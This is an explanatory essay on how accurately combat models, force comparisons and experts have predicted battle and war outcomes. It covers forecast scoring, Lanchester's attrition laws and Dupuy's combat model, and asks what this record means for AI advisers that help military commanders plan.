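# How reliable predictions of war outcomes have been, and what that means for AI military advisers

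## What does it mean to predict a war's outcome, and how is a prediction scored?

People have tried for more than a century to calculate how battles and wars will end. Some use combat models, which are equations or simulations that estimate losses, movement and the winner from the forces, weapons and conditions involved. Others compare states' populations, industries and armies, or ask experts. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to these methods, in software that helps staff plan operations.

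Suppose an AI adviser gives a plan an 85% chance of success. The commander must decide how much to trust that estimate before risking lives on it. That depends partly on what "success" means and partly on how accurate the adviser's earlier estimates were.

An AI adviser is a decision-support system that gives commanders or officials assessments, options or recommendations while a human makes the decision. Some AI advisers use a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text. If an AI adviser gives an attack an 85% chance of success, the commander can't tell from the number alone how it was produced. The system may have run a combat model a hundred times and counted 85 wins, in which case the figure describes the simulation and is only as good as its assumptions. It may have counted how often similar attacks succeeded in the past. Or a language model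 may have generated the figure the way it generates any other text, without counting anything.

*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues that as machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, good data and clear human judgement become more valuable. That judgement is hard to apply to forecasts. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, contrasts forecasts with software that identifies enemy vehicles. Operators can in principle check an identification against the vehicle and retrain the software if it was wrong. They cannot check a plan in advance, and the result may not show whether it was sound, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

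### Which outcome?

A forecast about a war can concern who wins a single battle, the losses or length of a campaign, who wins the whole war, or, most broadly, whether the winner gets what it went to war for. Losses and length are quantities, so a forecast of them can be nearly right. There is less evidence on the broader outcomes because there have been far fewer wars than battles, and historians who agree on who won a battle may still disagree on whether a government achieved its aim.

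The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much these outcomes can differ. American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks and removed Saddam Hussein's government. The American government also wanted a stable Iraq afterwards, but an insurgency kept its troops fighting for years. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman writes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks, and went to war on the intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country. A forecaster who gave a 95% chance to both the fall of Baghdad and a stable Iraq would have scored very well on the first prediction and very badly on the second.

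Military advisers sometimes assess the chances of initial military success separately from the chances of ultimate success. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, reviewed a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, an early version of what became the Bay of Pigs invasion. They considered the chances of initial military success favourable. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and that without either the Cuban army could eventually crush the beachhead. They then summed up the plan as having "a fair chance of ultimate success".

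The chiefs had privately put that chance at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). President Kennedy took "a fair chance" to mean favourable odds. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled taking it as a warning, while the commandant of the Marine Corps took it to mean that the plan should have worked. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people decades later what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*.

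A percentage removes that ambiguity and carries more information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts of world events from a forecasting tournament and rounded them to the coarser steps that phrases such as "likely" allow. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Nobody can score a percentage if the event is loosely worded. In *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch (2022) recounts a bet that Bryan Caplan and Raphael Frank made in 2008 on whether terrorism and riots in France would kill more than 500 people over the next ten years. When the ten years were up, they could not agree on the total. Caplan cited 256 deaths from terrorism and apparently none from riots. Frank's list went above 500 because it included the victims of an airliner that its co-pilot had crashed on French soil and many people killed by the police. A forecast that gives an 85%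 chance that a brigade will hold a named town on a named date leaves much less room for this kind of dispute than one that gives an 85% chance that "the operation succeeds".

### Retrodiction and forecast

Much of the evidence on combat models comes from retrodiction, which means reproducing the known result of a past battle or war. This is easier than forecasting a future one because the analyst already knows the answer. If a model has the wrong side winning, its builder can raise the weight of artillery or of the defender's morale until the right side wins. The model will then match the past but may be no better at predicting the next battle, a problem statisticians call over-fitting.

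The same thing happens without equations. Gleditsch notes that after the Taliban took over in 2021, many people called the fall of the Afghan government "predictable", and he calls such claims "post-dictions". People who score themselves this way come to overestimate how much they can foresee.

An out-of-sample test is stricter. The analyst builds the model on one set of cases, then tests it, without further adjustment, on cases that played no part in building it. Fitting the quirks of the first set doesn't help the model predict the second. In *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, Beck, King and Zeng (2000) call accuracy on this test the generally accepted gold standard for judging a statistical model.

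Research on a related question, where civil wars break out, shows how poorly a model can perform on data it was not fitted to. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues applied a much-cited model by James Fearon and David Laitin, whose data ended in 1999, to the following ten years. Many of the model's variables had been statistically significant, but it gave a probability above 50% to only two of the 33 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. Fearon and Laitin built the model to explain civil wars and never offered it as a forecasting tool, but a reader of their article could easily have expected it to predict more of them.

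If analysts try many versions of a model on the same held-back cases and keep the best one, they end up fitting the model to those cases. Ward and colleagues therefore put most trust in cases that the researchers did not have at all while they were modelling. This matters even more for language models, because the text they learned from may describe the battle in question and its result. A war that began after the model's training ended is a cleaner test.

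### Counting errors

The simplest score counts right answers, and it needs something to compare with. Suppose that attackers won 60 of 100 past battles. That 60% is the base rate: how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Somebody who knows nothing else and says "attacker" every time will be right 60 times and wrong 40 times. A model that is right 70 times makes 30 errors, so it removes a quarter of them:

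(40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25

This fraction is called the error reduction. If attackers had won 80 of the 100 battles, the same 70 right answers would have been worse than predicting an attacker victory every time. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that even the standard measure of relative military power predicts how militarised disputes between states end barely better than random guessing.

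Counting right answers treats a 55% forecast and a 99% forecast alike. The Brier score separates them. For each forecast it takes the gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It squares the gap and averages over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

| Stated chance of success | Cost if the plan succeeds | Cost if the plan fails |
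|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the error heavily penalises confident mistakes. A 90% forecast that fails receives more than three times the penalty of a 50% forecast. The score also encourages honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

A low Brier score can mislead when the event is rare. The civil war model scored 0.029 over the ten years, which looks very good beside 0.25. Ward and colleagues explain that it did so by correctly predicting peace for many countries. Their figures imply about 1,300 observations, each covering one country for one year. Since there were only 33 outbreaks, a forecaster who said "no war" every time would have scored about 0.025, slightly better than the model.

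### Calibration and ranges

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An adviser is well calibrated at 85% if 85 of every 100 plans given that chance of success succeed. Human advisers are often poorly calibrated. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

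The officials were giving quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and they presumably take more care over a real decision. But they were even more overconfident on the questions about the future. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but they lost the benefit of this by being too sure.

If the plans that the commander's adviser rates at 85% succeed less than 67.5% of the time, those ratings get a worse Brier score than rating them all at 50% would.

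A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very useful. In the hundred battles above, a forecaster who gives the attacker 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, but tells the commander nothing specific to today's battle. A second forecaster divides the battles into two groups of fifty. She gives the attacker 90% in one group, where attackers win 45 times, and 30% in the other, where they win 15 times. She is just as well calibrated, but scores 0.15 because she distinguishes battles the attacker is likely to win from those the attacker is likely to lose.

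A prediction of losses or duration needs a range instead of a single probability. An adviser might say with 90% confidence that an attack will cause between 400 and 900 casualties. Coverage is the share of such ranges that contain the true figure, and for 90% ranges it should be about 90%. If it is only 60%, the ranges are too narrow, and a staff that uses them to set aside hospital beds will have too many or too few far more often than it expects. A range of zero to a million casualties will nearly always contain the true figure but is useless, so if two advisers have the same coverage, the one with the narrower ranges is better.

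### Too few wars

All these scores need many forecasts, and there are few forecasts of war. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* points out that if a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, it is hard to know whether his judgement was flawed or he was unlucky. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their answers, according to Friedman's *War and Chance*, ranged from 30% or 40%, among teams told to be sceptical, to 95%, from the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit. Bin Laden was there, so the 95% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and the 30% estimate gets a worse score of 0.49. That one result cannot show that 95% was the sounder reading of the evidence.

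Even 20 forecasts leave considerable doubt about whether an adviser's probabilities are accurate. If an adviser correctly gives each of 20 plans an 85% chance of success, there is still about a one in fifteen chance that 14 or fewer will succeed. And a commander carries out only one of the plans on offer, so no one can score the forecasts for the others.

Some soldiers and scholars conclude that such numbers are not worth having. James Mattis, a Marine general who later became US defence secretary, wrote in 2008 that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of a military action by scientific means. Friedman replies that if outcomes were wholly unpredictable, nobody could say that one choice has a better chance than another, and most policy debates would be meaningless. A commander who chooses among the staff's proposed plans, known as courses of action, has already compared their chances,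 whether or not anyone put a number on them.

Pfaff would focus less on the machine's accuracy and more on how well the whole team of people and software notices its mistakes and adapts, since many military questions have no right answer to check against. That seems sensible for an assessment of what an enemy intends. It is less convincing for a forecast that a brigade has an 85% chance of holding a town on a given date, because anyone can check whether the brigade held it, and can score the adviser's record after a few hundred such forecasts.

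## Do attrition equations fit real battles?

Many combat models calculate losses with an attrition equation, which gives each side's rate of loss based on the size and effectiveness of the two forces. The best known come from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who in 1914 wanted to show mathematically why an army with modern weapons should concentrate its forces. Analysts have tested his equations against real battles since the 1950s.

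### The square law

Lanchester imagined two armies whose soldiers can all see the enemy. Each soldier picks a target and switches to another as soon as that one falls. Call the strengths of the two armies A and B. If each soldier in B puts *b* soldiers of A out of action per day, A's daily losses depend on how many soldiers B has. B's daily losses depend in the same way on how many soldiers A has:

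dA/dt = −*b*B

dB/dt = −*a*A

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A's strength changes, and the coefficients *a* and *b* measure how effective each army's soldiers are. Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

dA/dB = *b*B / *a*A, so *a*A dA = *b*B dB

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

*a*A² − *b*B² = constant

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls *a*A² and *b*B² the fighting strengths of the two armies. The difference between them never changes, so the army that starts with more fighting strength wins if both fight to the end. The result is known as the square law because doubling the number of soldiers quadruples an army's fighting strength, while doubling their effectiveness only doubles it.

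Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 600 of equal quality:

1,000² − 600² = 640,000 = 800²

The larger army destroys the smaller one and loses only 200 of its 1,000 soldiers. To fight on equal terms, each of the smaller army's 600 soldiers would have to be about 2.8 times as effective as an opposing soldier.

The law also implies that splitting an army weakens it. If the larger army had to fight the 600 in two halves of 500, one after the other, it would still win, but with only 374 survivors. In an example from MacKay, splitting reverses the result. An army that outnumbers its enemy two to one wins even when each enemy soldier is three times as effective, but if it has to fight in two halves, it loses and the enemy keeps nearly 60% of its force.

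### The linear and logarithmic laws

Lanchester thought ancient battles were different, because a man with a sword fights one opponent at a time. If a battle is a series of duels, extra men have to wait their turn and do nothing to speed up the enemy's losses. Soldiers who fire into an area without seeing their targets produce a similar result. The more enemies there are in the area, the more likely each shot is to hit one, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

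dA/dt = −*b*AB

dB/dt = −*a*AB

Dividing these equations gives dA/dB = *b*/*a*, so *a*A − *b*B now stays constant, which is the linear law. The 1,000 soldiers still beat the 600, but only 400 of them survive. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that an army can make up for poor skill with a fairly small increase in numbers under the square law, but not under the linear law.

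Later analysts added a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's. Disease and desertion can work this way, since a bigger army has more men who can fall ill or run away. Under this law, the armies of 1,000 and 600 shrink by the same percentage each day, and neither ever wins.

The laws therefore disagree about what happens to a side with more soldiers of equal quality:

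| Law | A side's losses depend on | Fighting it assumes | Losses of a side that outnumbers its enemy two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | The enemy's numbers | Aimed fire | Half the enemy's |
| Linear | Both sides' numbers | Unaimed fire or duels | The same as the enemy's |
| Logarithmic | Its own numbers | Disease, desertion and other losses unrelated to enemy numbers | Twice the enemy's |

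All three laws treat the coefficients as fixed for the whole battle. The square law also assumes that everyone is in range from the start, that fire spreads evenly over the enemy and that no reinforcements arrive, according to a US Army officer's study, *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1989). None of the equations includes a point at which an army gives up, so using them to predict a winner requires a separate rule for that.

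### Iwo Jima

In 1954 J. H. Engel published the first test of attrition equations to use daily figures. The American forces that landed on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in February 1945 had recorded their losses every day. For the Japanese, Engel knew only that the garrison started with 21,500 troops and that almost none remained at the end.

Stymfal (2022) reconstructs Engel's method in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*. Engel divided total Japanese losses by the sum of daily American strengths over the 36 days. This gave 0.0106 Japanese casualties per American per day, which he used to calculate how many Japanese were left each day. He then calculated American losses per Japanese soldier per day the same way and got 0.0544, about five times as high. He used the two rates to draw a curve of American strength over the battle, compared it with the real one by eye,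 and judged the fit good.

Stymfal measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. Engel's curve had an R² of 0.994. But when Stymfal fitted the other laws to the same data, the logarithmic law had an R² of 0.941 and the linear law 0.903. He also tried thousands of equations in between, and a wide range of them were above 0.99.

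Many equations fit partly because there are no daily Japanese figures to check them against. A model can have the garrison shrinking quickly or slowly, as long as it starts at 21,500 and ends near zero. The score also makes every model look more accurate than it is, because it measures American strength and not American losses. Strength jumped when 6,000 and then 13,000 reinforcements landed, and Stymfal entered those landings into each model, so every model reproduces the jumps. When he calculated the American loss coefficient separately for each day, it varied widely, although the law assumes that it is constant.

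Iwo Jima also matched Lanchester's assumptions unusually well. The defenders fought almost to the last man, the Americans attacked throughout, and neither side had room for large manoeuvres. Stymfal warns that models that fit Iwo Jima may not fit other battles.

### Comparing many battles

For most older battles, historians know only how many soldiers each side started with and how many it lost. Almost any attrition equation can fit those figures for a single battle, so analysts compare many battles and check whether the side with more soldiers lost fewer.

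Herbert Weiss compared Lanchester's equations with battles of the American Civil War in *Combat Models and Historical Data* (1966). In small battles, the larger side tended to lose fewer men than its enemy, as the square law predicts. Johnson reports that in battles with more than about 15,000 troops, each side tended to lose men in proportion to the number it had committed, regardless of the enemy's strength. This pattern is closer to the logarithmic law. Weiss concluded that Lanchester's equations had limited applicability. He also built a model that predicts the winner using only the fraction of its men that each side can lose before it stops fighting.

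In 1962 Daniel Willard plotted the ratio of the two sides' losses against the ratio of their numbers, both as logarithms, for land battles from 1618 to 1905. The slope of the line through the points should be +1 if the square law fits, 0 if the linear law fits and −1 if the logarithmic law fits. Willard expected a mixture of the square and linear laws, and therefore a slope between 0 and 1. The slopes he found ranged from −0.27 to −0.87.

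One possible explanation was that long battles include quiet periods when few soldiers are fighting. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, therefore chose 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of which lasted only two or three days. The slope was −0.594, again between the linear and logarithmic laws. With that slope, a side that outnumbered an enemy of equal quality two to one would lose about one and a half times as many men as the enemy. Under the square law, it would lose half as many. The correlation was only −0.26, so relative numbers accounted for about 7% of the variation in relative losses.

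A more exact version of the formula raised the slope only to −0.413. Fain got a positive slope, 0.466, by replacing the number of soldiers with combat power scores that accounted for weapons, terrain, posture and sometimes morale. She acknowledged that this distorted Lanchester's idea. The correlation was still only 0.30.

Fain then grouped the engagements by how well the defenders had prepared. Defenders in fortified positions inflicted losses at almost three times the attackers' rate, while attackers seemed to have the advantage against hasty defences. This makes the negative slopes harder to interpret. An army often brings extra troops because it has to attack a strong position, and the position, rather than the army's size, may explain its heavier losses.

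Johnson tested the square law on 157 mock battles at the US Army's desert training centre, where the law's assumptions seemed most likely to hold. Lasers and sensors recorded who hit whom, so the data were better than those from any war. The slope was −0.91, close to the logarithmic law, with an R² of 0.48. Johnson's main explanation was suppression, meaning that soldiers under fire take cover and shoot less, which a constant coefficient doesn't capture.

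### Two-sided daily data

A comparison of many battles mixes different armies, weapons and terrain. Daily figures from a single campaign avoid much of that problem, and researchers began publishing tests based on them in the 1990s.

Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The law did not fit with constant coefficients, but it did fit when they treated the campaign as three battles and chose new coefficients every six or seven days. A model that assumed constant daily casualties within each battle, without using the size of either army, fitted just as well. They concluded that the square law was neither proved nor disproved.

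The Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in the winter of 1944–45, gave researchers daily data for both sides. Jerome Bracken combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one weighted total for each army. He also wrote the three laws as a single equation:

dA/dt = −*b* B^*p* A^*q*

This is the square law when *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, the linear law when both equal 1, and the logarithmic law when *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. Bracken searched for the values that best matched ten days of the fighting, and reported in 1995 that the linear law fitted best. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), Ronald Fricker used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In his best equation, a side's losses depended on its own strength and not on the enemy's. The two studies reached different laws because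 they used different days, data and fitting methods.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained why this kept happening. They tested many combinations of *p* and *q* on the Ardennes and on Kursk, the huge tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1943. Many combinations fitted about equally well, so a small change in method could greatly change which one fitted best. None of the three basic laws fitted particularly well or was consistently better than the others.

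The Kursk records show which units were fighting each day. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, used them to exclude units that were not fighting. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) collects results from several of these studies. The figures below are R² values for losses.

| Data | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
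|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, soldiers only | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Kursk, soldiers and weapons | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Kursk, fighting units only | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, split into four phases | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |

Leaving out the idle units clearly improved the fit, and the linear law fit best. But that fit is hard to interpret, because Dinges let a computer choose how much weight to give each type of equipment, and the best result he found counted a tank the same as a single soldier. He also had only 14 usable days of data.

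The high scores in the last row come from *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), in which Thomas Lucas and Dinges split the battle into phases by what the Germans were doing: attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending against counterattacks or withdrawing. According to Pincombe and colleagues, using the average losses in each phase also gave an R² of 0.8. The number of soldiers on each side therefore added almost nothing to the fit once an analyst knew the kind of fighting.

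Pincombe and colleagues found a likely reason in the ammunition records. Soviet losses closely followed the amount of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89. This matches the linear law, except that Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers in place of the amount of fire. That substitution failed at Kursk because, for most of the battle, the amount of German fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers.

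### Fitting is not forecasting

Almost all these tests are retrodictions, and their methods make it easier for the equations to fit. Engel needed the total losses on both sides to calculate his coefficients, so his curve was bound to end near the actual figure. Johnson reports the criticism that Engel tested the model on the same data he used to estimate it. Fain mentions a study of Korean War battles that came within 1 to 13% of the actual casualties, but its method forced the model to match the start and end of each battle.

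Before a battle, a commander doesn't have those totals. He knows roughly how many soldiers he has and must guess *a* and *b*, which depend on training, terrain, surprise and much else. Coefficients from one battle don't seem to carry over to another. Dinges reports that Turker Turkes, in an earlier thesis, applied the values Bracken and Fricker had found for the Ardennes to Kursk, and they did not fit. The best-fitting exponents also vary greatly, and MacKay concludes from this that this type of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

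Even good records may not be enough to find the coefficients. In *Parameter Identification for Generalized Lanchester's Equations*, Culioli and Protopopescu (1990) invented a battle with known coefficients and tried to recover them from the troop numbers. When they added random errors of up to 1% to those numbers, one coefficient came out a third too low and another 60% too high.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, came closer to a real forecast. For each day of Iwo Jima and Kursk, they fitted the square law to the figures available so far and used it to predict the next day's strength. The R² for the predicted losses at Iwo Jima was between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how many earlier days they used. At Kursk it was negative for both armies every time, and for the Germans it fell as low as −9.96. A negative R² means the battle's average daily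 loss would have been a better prediction, although nobody knows that average until the battle is over.

Liang and colleagues' new equation fit Kursk better, with an R² of at least 0.24 for the Soviets and 0.98 for the Germans. It predicts each army's strength from that army's own recent figures, without using the enemy's. In its simplest form, it assumes that an army will lose the same share of its force tomorrow as it did today. This can help a staff plan replacements during a battle, but it can't help a commander decide beforehand whether to attack.

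### Should anyone still use them?

The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that built the databases behind most of these tests, thinks the question is settled for land warfare. Its director, Christopher Lawrence, lists nine tests between 1977 and 2004 in *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* and says that none established the square law and none really established the linear law. He adds that Lanchester did not think the equations should apply to ground combat. The institute has also compared battles from 1600–1900 with battles from 1904–1991. The relationship between the two sides' numbers and their losses looked much the same in both periods, which gives little support to Lanchester's idea that modern weapons had changed it.

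The institute continues the work of Trevor Dupuy, who developed a rival kind of combat model, so it is not neutral. Lawrence's summary is also a little too sweeping, since Bracken and Dinges both reported that the linear law fit their data best. But he is right that nobody has found a law with fixed coefficients that works from one land battle to the next.

Defenders of the equations argue that the tests have used the wrong battles. Fain suggested that the equations might describe losses adequately while forces are fighting, even if they fail over a long campaign with pauses. Iwo Jima supports this, as does the better fit at Kursk when Dinges left out idle units. MacKay adds that poor fits are to be expected, because people are unlikely to keep accurate daily records during the constant slaughter that the model assumes. Good records are more likely to describe a series of small, separate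 engagements.

This defence would be stronger if the equations beat simpler methods during continuous fighting. They did poorly on Fain's own short engagements, and at Inchon and Kursk, assuming constant or average losses worked as well as Lanchester's laws. The average from similar past fighting is therefore a sensible starting point for a staff estimating casualties, and an attrition equation should have to improve on that average before anyone relies on the equation.

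The equations are more useful for reasoning about tactics. MacKay explains that a tank commander who knows the difference between the square and linear laws can see why he should hide and spread out his tanks. The enemy then has to fire without clear targets and loses much of the benefit of greater numbers, while the hidden tanks can still aim. The commander doesn't need exact coefficients to reason this way. Culioli and Protopopescu would limit such models to education, training and qualitative assessment for commanders.

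Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, a report for the American Joint Staff, says that armed forces used computer simulations of war to help decide how to train, which weapons to buy or give up, how large forces should be and where to station them. Most of these simulations depended on an attrition formula, usually a form of the square or linear law, and Hartley says that nobody had validated any of those formulas. He proposed a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws instead, but said that confirming it would require daily figures for both sides from many more battles.

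Researchers still work with the equations. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) calls them a prevalent framework in combat simulation research and notes that analysts have applied them to the war in Ukraine. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) uses Lanchester's and Bracken's equations to compare strategies when the right model is uncertain. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) draws on the same literature to study how to divide forces between several battles.

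An AI adviser that bases its estimate on a combat model may rely on equations of this kind. Hartley took some comfort that simulations only advised officials, who would notice and correct a grossly wrong result. He worried more about subtler errors, whose effect nobody could determine.

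## Can models built from past battles pick the winner?

Attrition equations leave out much of what can decide a battle, such as surprise, terrain and morale. In the 1970s Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel and military historian, built a combat model that gave each of these a number. Army planners had few other ways to estimate who would win. Schwartz (1990), in *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, notes that the US Army's teaching text on planning showed staffs how to work out a force ratio, the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, but not how to turn that ratio into a chance of winning.

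### How Dupuy's model calculates a winner

Dupuy called his method the Quantified Judgment Model. It gives each side a combat power, P, which the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy’s Verities* (2019) writes as:

P = S × V × CEV

S is force strength. Analysts score each type of weapon by its lethality relative to other weapons, then combine the scores for all the weapons a side has. V stands for the circumstances: terrain, weather, season, air superiority, surprise, and posture (whether a side is attacking or defending, and how well it has dug in). Dupuy's full list had 73 variables, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Combat Power vs Combat Power* (2017).

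CEV, the combat effectiveness value, is a multiplier for how well one army fights, man for man, compared with another. The Dupuy Institute's *What Makes Up Combat Power?* (2017) lists what goes into it, including morale, training, experience, leadership, cohesion, doctrine and surprise. Surprise also counts towards V, so CEV and V overlap.

Only the ratio between the two sides matters for the result. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, a study for the Pentagon, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

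P₁/P₂ = (S₁ × V₁) / (S₂ × V₂) × CEV

If the ratio is above 1, side 1 should win. Suppose an attacker's force scores 60,000 and the defender's 30,000. The defender's prepared positions multiply his strength by 1.5 and the rough ground multiplies it by 1.4. (These numbers are invented.) If the armies are equally good, the ratio is:

60,000 / (30,000 × 1.5 × 1.4) = 0.95

The defender narrowly wins, despite having half the attacker's strength. If the attacker achieves surprise, with a multiplier of 1.3, the ratio rises to 1.24 and the attacker wins. The attacker also wins without surprise if his troops are 20% more effective, which raises the ratio to 1.14.

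An analyst can look up the weapons and the terrain, but not the effectiveness value. Hartley and colleagues, following Dupuy, calculated it backwards from the results of past battles. Suppose the attacker in the example did win, without surprise, and that his losses and the ground he gained correspond to a combat power ratio of 1.4. His effectiveness value must then have been 1.4 / 0.95, or about 1.47.

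This calculation puts everything the rest of the formula missed into the effectiveness value. If the terrain multiplier was wrong or the attacker was lucky, his troops will look better than they were. The calculation also weakens one of Dupuy's best-known claims, that the side with greater combat power always wins. Dupuy argued that whenever a smaller army won, its combat power must have been greater, but no battle could disprove this if the analyst takes the effectiveness value from the result.

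In 1990 Dupuy and the mathematician James Taylor turned the model into the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, which treats time as continuous instead of calculating a battle in separate steps. Dupuy used it that December to forecast American casualties in the coming war with Iraq.

### The tests of the 1970s

Dupuy's organisation built the first version of its model from 60 Second World War engagements. In 1973 it tested the model on 21 others and reported 95% accuracy. It then reported more than 90% accuracy on 52 engagements from the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1979 it reported about 85% on 66 engagements.

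These tests may be less out-of-sample than they look. In *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, Lawrence (2010) notes that it is unclear what the 95% measures, though he suspects it is the share of winners the model got right. Nobody published a formal report, and the figures seem to date from after Dupuy's team had used the same tests to correct the model. If so, the team had used the 21 engagements to build the model as well as to test it. Such corrections risk over-fitting, especially since, as Hartley points out, most models have more variables than historians have facts about any one battle. More than half of the 66 engagements in the 1979 test also came from the earlier sets.

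Dupuy's successors at least kept testing their models. Lawrence writes that his institute knows of no Pentagon combat model that has been validated more than once, and that most have never been validated.

### The 76 engagements

The Dupuy Institute ran a more careful test in 1996 and 1997, after Dupuy's death. It used 76 small engagements, fought mostly by battalions of several hundred soldiers: 23 from the First World War, 23 from the Second and 30 from later wars. Historians had gathered the data for other purposes, and the only change to the model beforehand was a casualty multiplier for the First World War. One employee ran the model and another, Lawrence, judged the results. The institute sold the model, so the test was not fully independent, but it published the results, including the failures.

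*Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)* (Lawrence, 1997) describes two runs of Dupuy's combat model on past battles. The first treated the two armies in every battle as equally effective. Its results showed what the effectiveness value "should have been", and the second run used that value. Lawrence claimed that the model picked the right winner about 75% of the time without human factors and 90% with them, excluding the First World War, for which Dupuy had not designed it.

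Lawrence's *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)* (1997) provides a simple rule for comparison, which is to pick the larger side. That side won 51 of the 76 battles. His percentages and case notes imply roughly the following numbers of correct results.

| Period | Battles | "The larger side wins" | Model, equal armies | Model, adjusted effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
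| Second World War | 23 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| After 1945 | 30 | 14 | 22 | 29 |
| All | 76 | 51 | 52 | 64 |

Across all 76 battles, the model's first run correctly predicted only one more winner than the simple rule did. It did worse than the rule in both world wars and clearly better after 1945, when small, well-equipped forces often beat larger ones. Excluding the First World War, it made about 14 errors, about a quarter fewer than the rule's 19. The weapon scores and multipliers therefore seem to improve predictions when force size alone is a poor guide. But Lawrence suspected that the model did better on the later wars than on the Second World War because of which battles were in the sample.

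The 90% figure is much weaker evidence because the model had already been given the result of each battle when it produced the effectiveness value for the second run.

The second run still got some battles wrong. At Tu-Vu in Vietnam, 7,000 Viet Minh overran 420 Moroccan defenders at a cost of 1,200 casualties. The model predicted a Moroccan win, even after the analysts gave the Viet Minh an effectiveness value of 1.2, according to *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* (Lawrence, 1997). It also predicted only 208 Viet Minh casualties. In two First World War battles, the adjusted value made a correct result wrong.

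Lawrence himself raised the main objection, that the second run would be meaningless unless the effectiveness values were fairly consistent from one battle to the next between the same armies. He argued that they were. American troops, for example, had an average advantage of 1.6 over the North Vietnamese army in three battles and 1.8 over the Viet Cong in six. If such values are stable, an analyst can apply a value from earlier battles to the next one.

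Hartley and colleagues' figures give this reply some support, but also show its limits. They calculated Germany's average effectiveness from 56 engagements and battles in the two world wars:

| Germany compared with | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Russia or the Soviet Union | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| Britain | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| United States | 0.49 | 1.23 |

The values for Russia and Britain are fairly steady over a quarter of a century, but the American value is not. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the Americans were fresh in 1918, while the Germans they fought were exhausted and expected to lose. An American planner who used the 1918 value in the next war would have overestimated his troops by a factor of about 2.5. The value can be uncertain even for a single battle. The institute used 2.5 for the difference between German and Soviet troops in one test on engagements from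 Kursk, then chose 3.0 for a later test on the same battle.

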